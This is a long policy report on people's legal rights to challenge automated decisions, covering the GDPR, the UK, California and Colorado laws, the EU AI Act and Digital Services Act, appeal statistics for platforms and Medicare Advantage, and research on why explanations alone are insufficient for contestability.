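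The figure of 126 drivers is a poor measure of the scale of the problem because it covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, leaving out everyone whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. The AP has not published a total. It calculated the fine from Uber's turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The maximum fine under the GDPR is 4 percent of worldwide turnover, or roughly €1.78 billion here, so Uber's fine was a little under half of the maximum.

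The drivers receive none of this money. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. A fine can stop a practice and warn other companies, but it does not reopen the drivers' accounts or replace their lost fares.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would make the contract exception much easier to use. According to PPC Land, the analysis of Uber's conduct would have looked different under that text.

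### The same trigger in Britain and California

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may generally let software make significant decisions alone. The old prohibition now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data. When software alone makes a significant decision, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

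The change matters most to people who do not appeal. Under the EU rule, an organisation without a valid exception breaks the law as soon as its software makes a decision, whereas under the British rule it complies if it offers safeguards, even if hardly anyone uses them.

The new British safeguards apply only to decisions with "no meaningful human involvement". This wording is clearer than "solely" because a reviewer who only presses a button does not count, but it still excludes any decision in which a person played a real part. For example, if staff really do make every decision in the trial of a model for Universal Credit reviews, the safeguards do not apply, and claimants have to rely on the ordinary appeal rights in benefits law.

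The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, has long advised that a reviewer must be able to change the decision and that the review must be more than a token gesture. It has also been preparing guidance on the new provisions. The government can define "meaningful involvement" more precisely through regulations, so the scope of the right could change without a new Act.

California's privacy regulator has adopted similar rules, and businesses that use automated decision-making must comply with them from January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. They define substantial replacement as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change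 the decision. The rules apply to decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare.

California law requires a business to tell people before it uses automated decision-making technology and usually to let them opt out, a right that the GDPR does not provide in the same form. The business can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision, and it must let the person submit information for the reviewer to consider. The business can therefore choose whether a human makes the decision or reviews it afterwards, and it has good reason to choose review if it expects few appeals.

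The rules are part of a consumer privacy law that applies only to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, so they do not protect a Californian whose state benefit stops because of a faulty computer match.

### Decisions that software only influences

Some newer laws also cover decisions in which a person takes part. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and public benefits.

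Article 86 of the AI Act would cover a decision by a caseworker who considered a risk score carefully and then agreed with it, while Article 22 of the GDPR would not. However, Article 86 gives the person a right only to an explanation, not to human review or a new decision, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Someone who found a mistake in the explanation would have to use another law to get the mistake corrected.

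Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that an organisation has broken the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products and AI systems. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but it does not decide individual appeals. Article 85 complaints therefore give the authority evidence, while Article 86 gives people material for an appeal that they have to bring elsewhere.

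An amending regulation that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Articles 85 and 86 are in a separate chapter of the Act, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But Article 86 depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in the postponed part. People may therefore have a formal right that they cannot effectively use until December 2027.

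The Platform Work Directive gives much stronger rights to a smaller group. It covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers, including the self-employed. It takes effect through national laws, which EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to pass. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) notes that countries were still passing them in August.

Under the directive, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and can speak to a contact person about it. They can then request a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay adequate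 compensation.

Under these rules, an Uber driver whom the software suspected of taking detours would have kept working until a person had looked at the case, and would have received reasons on the day of any suspension. Because the duty to explain covers decisions "taken or supported by" automated systems, a platform can't avoid it by adding a human at the end. But the directive can't guarantee that the human reviews cases well, and a reviewer with 300 flags to clear in a shift may agree with nearly all of them.

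Colorado's SB 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027, replaced a broader 2024 state AI law that never came into force. It applies when automated technology materially influences an important decision about a person, in areas such as employment, housing and lending. The person must receive notice and, after an unfavourable decision, an explanation of the technology's role. They can also ask for incorrect data to be corrected and for a human to reconsider the decision.

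But Colorado requires the organisation to provide human review only to the extent that it is "commercially reasonable". The EU's phrase "solely automated" limits which decisions qualify for review, whereas Colorado's limits the review a person gets once a decision qualifies. The organisation makes the initial judgement about what is reasonable, and it can point to the cost of each review. Small claims are therefore the most likely to be denied review, as they are under the American due process test that Citron criticised.

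A court order also limits Colorado's enforcement of its law. The state's attorney general is responsible for enforcing the law, so if a company refuses an applicant a review in early 2027, there may be nobody who can make it provide one.

### Decisions by online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to online platforms of all kinds since February 2024, bases its requirements on what the platform did, regardless of whether a human was involved. Under Article 17, a company that hosts users' content must give a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a post, cuts off payments, or suspends an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. The statement must include the facts, the rule the company applied, the options for challenging the decision, and whether the company used automated means to find the content or make the decision.

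Article 20 of the DSA gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise how complaints are decided, so the platform cannot rely on software alone. The DSA allows a fully automated first decision and requires human involvement only in the appeal, much as California's appeal option does.

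People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. This right is unusual because the complaints can reveal false negatives as well as wrongful removals. The evidence is still incomplete because it leaves out posts that nobody reported.

If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. The platform pays the fees if the user wins, and a user who loses does not have to cover the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith. The body cannot impose its decision on the platform, so a user who wants a binding result must go to court.

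To prevent abuse of appeals, Article 23 requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. Platforms must judge each case on factors such as the number of unfounded complaints, their share of the total, and the person's intentions, so someone who loses several reasonable appeals should not lose access to the process. Articles 20, 21 and 23 generally exempt micro and small businesses, which partly addresses Adobe's concern about the cost of internal review.

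### Disclosure without a right to challenge

Australia's new rule provides the least. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it, and the decision could significantly affect a person's rights or interests. The policy must list the kinds of information and decisions involved.

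The duty applies even when software only contributes to a decision. But the person affected receives no individual notice or explanation, and no new right to a review. If the duty had existed during Robodebt, the government's privacy policy would have mentioned that a program was helping to raise welfare debts. A recipient would still not have learned that the program had averaged her income, which she needed to know to dispute the debt. The policies may be more useful to journalists and campaigners than to the people the decisions affect.

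### The rights compared

The table leaves out general rights to go to court and older appeal rights in areas such as benefits law.

| Law | Trigger | Notice | Explanation | Human review | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Yes, including the logic involved | Yes, on request: procedure and principles applied | Yes, by the organisation, where an exception allows the decision | May 2018 |
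| EU: DSA, Articles 17, 20 and 21 | Platform restricts content, payments or an account; also covers refusals to act on a report | Yes, with use of automation | Yes: facts and rule applied | Yes, on complaint; then an outside body whose decision is not binding | February 2024 |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | Yes | Yes, on request: the logic involved | Yes | February 2026 |
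| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on output of a listed high-risk system, with harmful effects | Yes, a separate duty from December 2027 | Yes: system's role and main elements of the decision | No | August 2026 on paper; high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| EU: Platform Work Directive | Automated system takes or supports a decision about a platform worker | Yes | Yes, with written reasons for account closures | Yes, with an answer within two weeks; a human must also decide on closures | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
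| Australia: Privacy Act amendment | Program makes, or substantially and directly contributes to, a significant decision | In the privacy policy only | No | No | 10 December 2026 |
| California: automated decision rules | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in a significant decision | Yes, before use | Yes, on request | Yes, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | January 2027 |
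| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Technology materially influences an important decision | Yes | Yes, after an unfavourable decision | Only where "commercially reasonable" | January 2027, with enforcement limited by court order |

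## Who appeals, and how often do they win?

Few people appeal the decisions that platforms and insurers make about them, but those who do often win. The best figures come from content moderation in the EU and private Medicare plans in the United States. The main measures in both are the appeal rate (the share of decisions that people appeal) and the overturn rate (the share of decided appeals that reverse the original decision). Because people choose which decisions to appeal, a high overturn rate does not mean that an organisation gets most of its decisions wrong.

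### Complaints to platforms in the EU

In the first two years of the DSA, users appealed 165 million content moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems. The platforms reversed 30 percent of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, 99 percent of moderation decisions enforced the platforms' own terms rather than removing content that someone had reported as illegal, so most appeals were probably about whether a company had applied its own rules correctly.

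Platforms used to report appeal figures in different formats and categories, which made them hard to compare. The EU then introduced a common template, first used in reports covering the second half of 2025 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation*, 2026). In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard combined the figures from the largest platforms. These platforms disclosed the outcomes of 45.3 million complaints and had fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1 percent of them. Excluding TikTok, which received the most complaints, the rate was 35.5 percent.

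The total leaves out Google Search, which reported 17.8 million complaints but not their outcomes. If Google had rejected all of them, the overall rate would fall to 28 percent, and if it had accepted all of them, the rate would rise to 56 percent. The rates for individual services vary far more:

| Service | Complaints, second half of 2025 | Reversed, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 515,000 | 93.5% |
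| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 427,000 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 131,000 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |

The shopping services reverse the most decisions. This may be because sellers lose money when their listings disappear and can often fix the problem by sending a missing document. YouTube's low rate is harder to interpret. Its first decisions may be unusually good, its users may file many hopeless complaints, or its reviewers may be reluctant to change decisions.

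Social media users appeal few of the platforms' decisions. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms Under the Digital*, counted 630 million statements of reasons that the eight largest social media platforms sent to the EU's public database in the same six months. Even if all 45.3 million complaints had concerned those decisions, users would have appealed only about 7 percent of them. The true share is probably lower, because the complaints also include disputes about shopping listings and about posts that platforms left up.

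These figures come from the platforms themselves. Trujillo and colleagues did not cover complaint outcomes in their main analyses, but they found problems with the quality of every platform's reporting. YouTube, for example, reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. The overturn rates also combine decisions by software with decisions by human moderators. Earlier studies found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation in one set of disclosures but did not record the corresponding actions as fully automated in another. A reliable overturn rate for automated decisions alone therefore cannot be calculated.

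Most of the platforms published a second round of harmonised reports in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Maynard compiled his figures in May, so they do not include that round.

### Suspended for complaining

According to Maynard, the largest platforms suspended people from the complaint system for unfounded complaints 1,654,304 times under Article 23 of the DSA in the second half of 2025. That is twice as often as they suspended users for repeatedly posting clearly illegal content. They suspended people only 438 times for unfounded reports about other people's content.

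YouTube issued 1,516,915 of the suspensions for unfounded complaints, roughly one for every five complaints it decided. That is more than 8,000 a day, so its staff can hardly have weighed each person's record and intentions, as the article requires, and software probably made most of these decisions. YouTube may be receiving many junk complaints, which would also help to explain its low overturn rate. But the suspended users may include people who lost several reasonable cases, and they cannot use the complaint system while suspended, even if they have a stronger case.

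### Out-of-court disputes

Very few users whose complaints are rejected take their case to an independent dispute body. The largest platforms rejected about 27.6 million complaints in the second half of 2025, and users submitted 14,989 disputes to these bodies, about one for every 1,800 rejections. The platforms lost 85.5 percent of the 7,770 decided disputes. Maynard suggests that only strong cases may get this far, or that the platforms' own reviewers may be too generous to their employers. A third explanation is that platforms often fail to defend their decisions at all.

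Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, and is free for users. When it accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform does not send it within 30 days, the Centre may make a default decision in the user's favour, even though nobody has reviewed the content.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026. In cases where it reviewed the content, the Centre upheld the platform's decision 1,193 times and overturned it 1,714 times, an overturn rate of 59 percent. It also made 7,378 default decisions. Counting these as overturned would raise the rate to 88 percent.

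The higher figure measures how often users won, but it is a poor guide to how often platforms were wrong. A user wins by default when the platform fails to cooperate, perhaps because it cannot find its own records, but the post may still have broken the rules.

The effect differs by type of dispute. The default figures in the table are approximate, and the one for suspended accounts is the total minus the other two.

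| Type of dispute | Decided after review | Overturned after review | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Platform left content up | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

When the Centre could see the content, platforms won about two-thirds of disputes over suspended accounts. But Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts. Including default decisions would raise the overturn rate for suspended accounts from the lowest in the table to the highest, at well over 90 percent.

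Even the 59 percent depends on who brings the cases. Nearly half of the Centre's decisions after review concerned posts that someone had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up. Organisations that monitor hate speech brought many of these cases. Three of them, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, accounted for more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, and the Centre sided with them 68 percent of the time. These organisations know the platforms' rules and choose which posts to dispute, so their success rate is a poor guide to an ordinary user's chances.

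The same problem affects other bodies. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) reports that User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of its concluded cases in 2025. But in 66 percent of the disputes where the platform was supposed to supply the restricted content, User Rights decided on the basis of missing information. Two User Rights employees co-wrote the article. The 85.5 percent that platforms reported losing across all the bodies probably also includes many defaults.

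Winning a dispute does not guarantee a remedy, because the decisions are not binding. The final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in almost 90 percent of TikTok cases but in about 13 percent of cases involving Meta's platforms. Users got what they asked for in 69 percent of TikTok cases and fewer than 7 percent of Meta cases. Appeals Centre Europe has sent the platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three monitoring organisations, and knows of only a handful that the platforms have carried out. In March 2026 another organisation disputed hundreds of racist Instagram posts about a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. The Centre sided with the organisation on all 20 posts it had reviewed, but several of the posts stayed up.

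### Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. About half of its beneficiaries are in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. Nearly all members of these plans need prior authorisation for some services, meaning the insurer must approve the care before it will pay.

The most complete figures are for 2024, from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests that year and fully or partly denied 4.1 million of them (7.7 percent). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the denials that were appealed. About 3.6 million denials went unchallenged.

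Some reversals corrected a wrong decision, while in others the doctor had probably left out a document and supplied it later. Either way, the patient may have waited longer for care that the insurer eventually agreed to cover.

Denial rates are a poor way to compare insurers. UnitedHealth denied 12.8 percent of requests and Elevance 4.2 percent. But UnitedHealth received one request per member and Elevance three, so each issued about 13 denials per 100 members. An insurer that requires approval for many routine services can have a lower denial rate than another and still refuse as much care.

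KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers 2025, the first year for which a new federal rule made insurers publish prior authorization figures. The largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 percent of standard requests and reversed 67 percent of the denials that people appealed. The denial rate seems to have risen since 2024 and the reversal rate to have fallen, but differences in method may explain most of the change. The 2025 figures cover only six insurers, with 69 percent of members, and exclude appeals of denied urgent requests. They are also weighted by membership, so UnitedHealth counts for more than its share of requests. The new rule does not require insurers to report how many denials people appealed, so 2024 is the latest year for which KFF gives an appeal rate.

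In the 2025 figures, insurers also reversed 47 percent of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43 percent in plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace. Medicare Advantage differs in that a case automatically goes to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its own denial. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this leads insurers to review their denials more carefully at the first appeal. If so, the high overturn rate in Medicare Advantage partly reflects a better appeal process, and a lower rate elsewhere could mean that reviewers are less willing to change a decision.

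### The nH Predict lawsuit

The data behind KFF's overturn rates do not record whether software helped make a decision. KFF thinks the short median response time, about a day, probably reflects growing use of technology such as AI, but the insurers' figures cannot confirm this. The best-known attempt to establish software's role in insurers' decisions is a lawsuit against UnitedHealth.

The estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth in 2023. They allege that the companies used nH Predict, an algorithm that projects how long a patient will need care, to deny payment for care after hospital stays. The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide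 insurance claims, so the main question is whether the company kept that promise.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) leaves for later in the case whether nH Predict is used to make coverage decisions. One of the plaintiffs' two main pieces of evidence is a Senate investigation from October 2024, cited by the court, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is suggestive, but the company brought in the contractor and the tool together, so the timing cannot show which of them caused the rise.

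The other evidence comes from the health news site STAT, which reported, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, that internal documents showed managers setting a goal for staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the length the algorithm projected. If that is true, a doctor's signature on a denial would mean little, because staff would be under pressure to agree with the software. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth division, said the tool is a guide to what care a patient may need and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

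As in the dispute over Uber's drivers, the company's internal records are needed to establish what its human reviewers did. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgement, and how the company evaluated and rewarded the staff who recommend care. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data. The court also accepted the company's claim that it does not use the tool for patients in rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, so the case is about skilled nursing facilities.

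Denial rates for those facilities vary widely among insurers. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026), the inspector general examined 19 Medicare Advantage organisations in June 2024. They denied 12 percent of requests for skilled nursing care overall, but individual insurers ranged from 0.4 to 23 percent. The three largest denied more than most of the others. An insurer's own practices evidently have a large effect on its denial rate, but software is only one of the practices that could explain the gap.

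The lawsuit is still far from a verdict. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the parties new deadlines in May for arguing whether the case can proceed as a class action. In August they were still disputing whether UnitedHealth could add another defence, according to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). A win for the plaintiffs would establish only that the company broke its promise about who decides, not that each denial was medically wrong.

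### Why most people do not appeal

Michigan's unemployment agency eventually reversed most of the penalties that nobody had appealed, so the lack of appeals there was not a sign that people agreed. In other cases, people may not appeal because they accept the decision.

The Medicare figures also suggest that whether people appeal depends on more than the strength of their case. KFF reports that in traditional Medicare, the part that the government runs itself, people appealed only 1.5 percent of denials for medical equipment such as powered wheelchairs in 2022, but 63.9 percent of those appeals succeeded. They appealed 19.6 percent of denials for non-emergency ambulance journeys, and only 26.3 percent succeeded. Ambulance companies may appeal even when their chances are poor because they make repeated journeys for the same patient and have a lot of income at stake. Among Medicare Advantage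 insurers, the appeal rate ranged from 1.6 percent at Kaiser to 19.9 percent at CVS. Differences between patients are unlikely to explain such a wide range, so the insurers' procedures and the doctors' habits probably matter too.

Many people do not know that they can appeal, or where. Appeals Centre Europe says all the platforms it covers should do more to tell users about dispute bodies. It received only eight eligible disputes about Pinterest in about six months. Other users know the bodies exist but misunderstand what they do. User Rights rejected 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received as inadmissible, about half because the law did not cover them.

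People seem to appeal more when a local organisation helps them. Appeals Centre Europe had its busiest month in March 2026, which it attributes to organisations submitting disputes. Belgium and Slovakia, where two of the hate speech monitors are based, are among its top five countries for eligible disputes per head.

Interviews give a better idea of what stops people from appealing. In *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala and colleagues (2024) studied people seeking land deeds near Chennai, India, and affordable housing near Boston. Neither service used algorithms. The researchers chose these services because governments are developing algorithms for similar ones, and they wanted to know what already prevents people from challenging a decision.

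In India, researchers spoke to members of the Irula, a historically marginalised indigenous community. Applying for a deed meant losing a day's wages, travelling to a distant office and paying for photocopies, and officials sometimes claimed never to have received the application. People also feared retaliation. Residents of one village said that a council leader had pushed them down the list for government housing because they had not supported him in an election. Several women were reluctant to meet officials alone, and some said that, unlike educated people, "we can't speak well or courageously". But the applicants were willing to challenge decisions if they could do it together, for example by sending a letter from several families.

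In the Boston area the burdens of appealing were similar, but some people did not want to appeal. Applicants generally had ten days to answer a letter from the housing authority, which is difficult for someone without a stable address. Immigrants, people who spoke little English and people with cognitive impairments often saw an appeal as risky or pointless. The authority refused one woman from El Salvador priority for housing. Her case manager persuaded her to appeal and she won, but she never understood why she had been refused. She told the researchers she would not appeal again, because she was grateful to be in the country and didn't "wanna bother anybody."

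Her case shows that people may need more than information to appeal. She had someone to explain the refusal, and a clearer letter would not have changed her mind about appealing. It helped her to have someone she trusted, who spoke her language and did most of the work. In India, staff from a local charity gave similar help by preparing applications, going with people to meetings and following up with officials.

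The study cannot show how common each barrier is. It involved a few dozen people, and the researchers found many of them through charities, lawyers and case managers, so people with no helper are probably underrepresented. Software may also add barriers that this study could not observe. Karusala and colleagues cite research suggesting that vulnerable people subject to AI decisions about loans, hiring or medical diagnosis often defer to the system's authority and feel indebted rather than wronged.

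### Challenging a system together

People can also challenge a system as a group, through lawsuits, protests or campaigns. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analyses 43 such cases from a public database of AI incidents, earlier research and the news. They include campaigns against data centres and protests by Google employees as well as challenges to automated decisions. The cases can't be used to estimate a success rate, because the researchers looked for varied and well-documented cases, and a challenge that failed quietly would rarely have reached the news.

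The quickest wins came when the harm was obvious, one organisation was clearly responsible, and it could easily go back to human judgement. Within days of the 2020 A-level results, which universities use for admission, the British government dropped the algorithm that had set the grades and used teachers' assessments instead. In the same year Stanford University withdrew an algorithm for allocating COVID-19 vaccines, which had assigned only seven of the first 5,000 doses to its resident doctors.

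Cases about public benefits took much longer. Arkansas introduced an algorithm to set disabled people's hours of home care under Medicaid, and nearly half of them had their hours cut substantially. Officials called it "much more objective" than human assessors and pointed out that some people had gained hours. When recipients sued, the state argued that they first had to finish its own appeals process, but the state's Supreme Court rejected that argument. The state paid people what they had lost but resisted an audit, and it gave up the algorithm only after lawsuits and a public outcry. Its case-by-case concessions helped the people who complained while the system continued to cut other people's care.

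Idaho refused to reveal the formula it used to set budgets for disabled people's care, claiming it was a trade secret. The plaintiffs in K.W. v. Armstrong then switched from arguing that the formula was wrong to arguing that the state had denied them any meaningful chance to contest the cuts. They could make this argument without seeing the formula. Teachers in Houston, whose school district evaluated them with a secret statistical model, also relied on due process and won a favourable settlement.

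Pi and colleagues conclude that winning and enforcing the win are separate stages, and Idaho is their clearest example. In 2017, the plaintiffs obtained a commitment to replace the system, but by 2026, fourteen years after the dispute began, the state had still not fully carried it out.

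## What must a person know to show that a decision was wrong?

A person who appeals has to give some reason to think the decision was wrong, but the organisation usually holds most of the evidence. Researchers have mainly proposed to address this by explaining the model's decisions. Several recent papers argue that explanations are not enough, because someone can fully understand a decision and still be unable to show that it was wrong.

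### The case for explanation

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell made the best-known case for explanation in a 2017 article on counterfactual explanations, which tell people what change to their data would have changed the result. The CJEU suggested this approach for credit scores. Software can find a counterfactual by trying small changes until the result changes, so the organisation doesn't have to disclose how the model works. Laypeople can also understand the answer. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) quotes the three's claim that counterfactuals provide "valuable information for data subjects to exercise their right to contest".

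Selbst and Barocas (2018) described how people could combine an explanation with their intuition to find a mistake. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) give the example of an explanation showing that requesting a larger loan made approval more likely. Most people would expect the opposite, so the applicant has a reason to suspect an error.

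*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) treats explanation as necessary for a challenge, which would otherwise be arbitrary. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on justification. A lender may explain a refusal by saying that it took the applicant's age into account. To justify the refusal, it would have to show that its policy and the law allow this, perhaps because the loan has to end before the applicant retires.

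### Two ways for a refusal to be wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues start from the lender's question of whether the applicant will repay. Nobody can observe that in advance, so the lender estimates the probability of repayment from recorded facts and approves the loan if the estimate is above a threshold. In an invented example, the threshold is 80 percent and the lender's model gives an applicant called Elena 76 percent, so the lender refuses her.

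Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision normatively incorrect if it is wrong about the person, and epistemically incorrect if it is wrong about what the data warrant. Refusing Elena was normatively incorrect if she would have repaid. It was epistemically incorrect if, say, 85 percent of people with the same facts repay, because a correct estimate would then have been above the threshold.

A lender can correctly estimate an applicant's chance of repaying and still refuse someone who would have repaid. If Elena's 76 percent estimate is accurate, 76 of every 100 applicants like her would have repaid, yet the lender refuses them all. The lender accepts such errors when it chooses a threshold.

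Let p(x) be the true probability that a person with facts x repays, and let τ be the threshold. The data warrant approval if p(x) > τ. But the lender has only the model's estimate, p̂, and the facts on file, x̃, so it approves if p̂(x̃) > τ. Its decision can therefore differ from what the data warrant if the model's estimate is inaccurate or the file is wrong.

This approach takes the lender's aim and threshold for granted. That helps applicants, since most disputes end in negotiation and a lender can hardly reject its own standards. But it doesn't help when the rule itself is faulty, like the one that required Dutch parents to repay their whole childcare benefit over a small mistake.

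### Why a strange explanation is weak evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants and looked for changes to an application that would reverse the model's decision. The model refused one applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved 1,382, and it seems absurd to refuse someone for asking for 38 too little.

Two nearly identical applications should normally get the same decision, so the model must be wrong about one of them, but the explanation doesn't show which. The lender may be wrong to refuse 1,344 or to approve 1,382. If the mistake is approving 1,382, the lender could admit it and still refuse the applicant.

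Suppose a lender means to approve only people with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying, but its faulty model approves those whose true chance is between 25 and 75 percent and refuses everyone else. It refuses an applicant with a 20 percent chance and approves a very similar one with 26 percent. The refused applicant can fairly complain of inconsistency, but the correct decision was to refuse both.

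Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) feeds a model many slight variations of a person's data and fits a simple formula to the results, which gives each fact a weight. For the same German applicant, LIME gave the amount requested a positive weight, meaning that asking for more helped. If larger loans are harder to repay, the model's estimates must be off somewhere near this applicant's case. But an estimate can be off and still fall on the right side of the threshold. For example, the invented lender's model correctly approves someone it gives an 80 percent chance of repaying, though their true chance is 60 percent.

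A third method, Anchors, finds a short rule that almost always determines the model's decision, whatever else is true of the person. In the German data, one such rule was that the model refused applicants with a low current account status who wanted a loan for more than 31 months. An applicant might object that people with good savings should get a long loan. If that is right, the model wrongly refuses some people who have good savings but meet the conditions of its refusal rule.

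Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that this, too, shows only an error somewhere nearby, but their argument is weaker here. The appellant in their example is outside the group that the intuition covers. If she were inside it, and the intuition were correct, refusing her would be wrong by their own definition. She would then need only to prove that good savings really are enough, without using Anchors, though such rules of thumb often have exceptions.

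The German model was also unusually inaccurate. It classified 68 percent of the applicants in the test data correctly, which is slightly worse than approving everyone, since 70 percent of the applicants in the dataset were good risks. The proofs don't depend on this model, but a real lender's model would probably produce fewer absurd counterfactuals.

### What would justify reversing Elena's refusal

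Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. One is disagreement between equally good models, known as predictive multiplicity. Suppose the lender trains 100 models on the same data in the same way, changing only arbitrary settings such as the random numbers that start the process. All 100 predict about equally well overall, but 58 put Elena below the threshold and 42 put her above it. Whichever decision her data warrant, at least 42 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random has at least a 42 percent chance of misjudging her data. In general, the chance is at least the share of models on the smaller side of the disagreement.

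This figure describes the lender's way of choosing a model. It doesn't mean that Elena's refusal has a 42 percent chance of being wrong, because that depends on which answer the data warrant, which the models cannot be used to determine. Freiesleben and colleagues don't say how much disagreement should lead a lender to reverse its decision. A split of 58 to 42 is a good reason for someone to look at the file, but hardly a reason to approve the loan. Agreement among the models would not prove much either, since 100 models trained on the same flawed data may all make the same mistake.

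An appeal based on wrong data about the person is much harder to dismiss. Suppose Elena finds that her file still lists a €3,000 card debt she paid off last year. The lender corrects the entry, runs the same model again and gets 84 percent. It now has to approve the loan or admit that it doesn't trust its own model. To make this argument, Elena needs to see her file, prove the correct value and learn what the result would have been with it, but she doesn't need to understand the model. The averaged wages in Michigan were errors of this kind, because the agency treated a guess about each week's earnings as a fact.

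Freiesleben and colleagues use the term "overruling evidence" for facts that the model ignored and that outweigh the rest. Suppose that Elena's file is accurate and that 76 percent is the right estimate for the facts in it. But she has signed a contract for a permanent job starting next month, and the model doesn't consider future jobs. If 90 percent of similar applicants with such a contract repay, the refusal is wrong given everything the lender now knows. The lender probably has no data on such contracts to establish that figure, though, so Elena has to persuade someone there that hers matters enough to change the decision.

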